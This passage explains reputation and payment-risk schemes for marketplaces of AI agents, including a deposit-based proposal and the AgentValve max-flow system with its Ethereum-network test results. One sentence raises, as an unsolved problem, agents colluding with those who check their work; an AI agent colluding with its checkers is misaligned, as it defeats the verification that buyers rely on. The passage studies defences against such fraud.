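All of these schemes work less well when one party can pose as many raters. A platform can require proof of purchase, but this only makes false ratings more expensive, as on Amazon. If a merchant buys its own pyjamas for 20 dollars and the platform keeps 10%, each fake rating costs the merchant 2 dollars. Where agents pay each other directly on a blockchain, the cost may be only the transaction fees.

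Chishti and Oyinloye would require larger deposits from agents with weaker evidence of competence. Their system would also keep separate records for each type of work and give more weight to stricter checks. When a buyer needs a security audit, an agent with 500 debugging jobs verified only by automated tests would therefore not outrank one with 30 expert-reviewed audits. The proposal is conceptual, and it leaves open how to stop agents from colluding with those who check their work, though Chishti and Oyinloye suggest assigning checkers at random.

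*AgentValve* limits how much money fake ratings can put at risk. It builds on Bazaar's maximum-flow rule, so a payment goes through only if the links from buyer to seller have enough capacity for the full amount. The system then reserves that capacity so no other payment can use it. A good report from the buyer releases the capacity and adds a direct link to the seller worth the amount paid. A bad report destroys the reserved capacity.

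Suppose honest agents have two links, each worth 10 dollars, to a fraudster's accounts. The fraudster can create a thousand more accounts and give the links between them any value, but honest buyers never have more than 20 dollars at risk at once. A new seller can get its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's value, so it gains nothing by splitting the fee among many accounts.

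The researchers tested this on a network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links derived from Ethereum transactions in 2026, to which they added up to 10,000 fake identities. Under rules that added up positive feedback, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. Under *AgentValve*, it stayed at the original limit. That result follows from the rule itself, because the test kept the honest agents' links to the fraudster fixed. The test therefore doesn't show how careful honest agents would be in forming such links.

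Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by leaving false bad reports, but they must first pay honest sellers. If routes can be up to 16 links long, each dollar they pay can destroy at most 15 dollars of capacity. In the Ethereum network, the average damage per dollar paid peaked at 3.6 dollars.

This protection blocks many honest payments when few agents have dealt with one another. In the Ethereum network, 44% of sampled payments would have failed regardless of route length, because the links could not carry enough. The tightest limits on routes let through 13% of payments, and the loosest let through 50%. In a denser simulated network of 8,192 agents, generous limits let every payment through. Processing a typical payment costs 4 to 21 cents.

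The 20-dollar limit applies at any one moment, not to total losses. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the system releases the reserved capacity and the fraudster can use it again. If a buyer is happy with 20-dollar pyjamas falsely labelled as organic and leaves a good report, the merchant can put another 20 dollars at risk.
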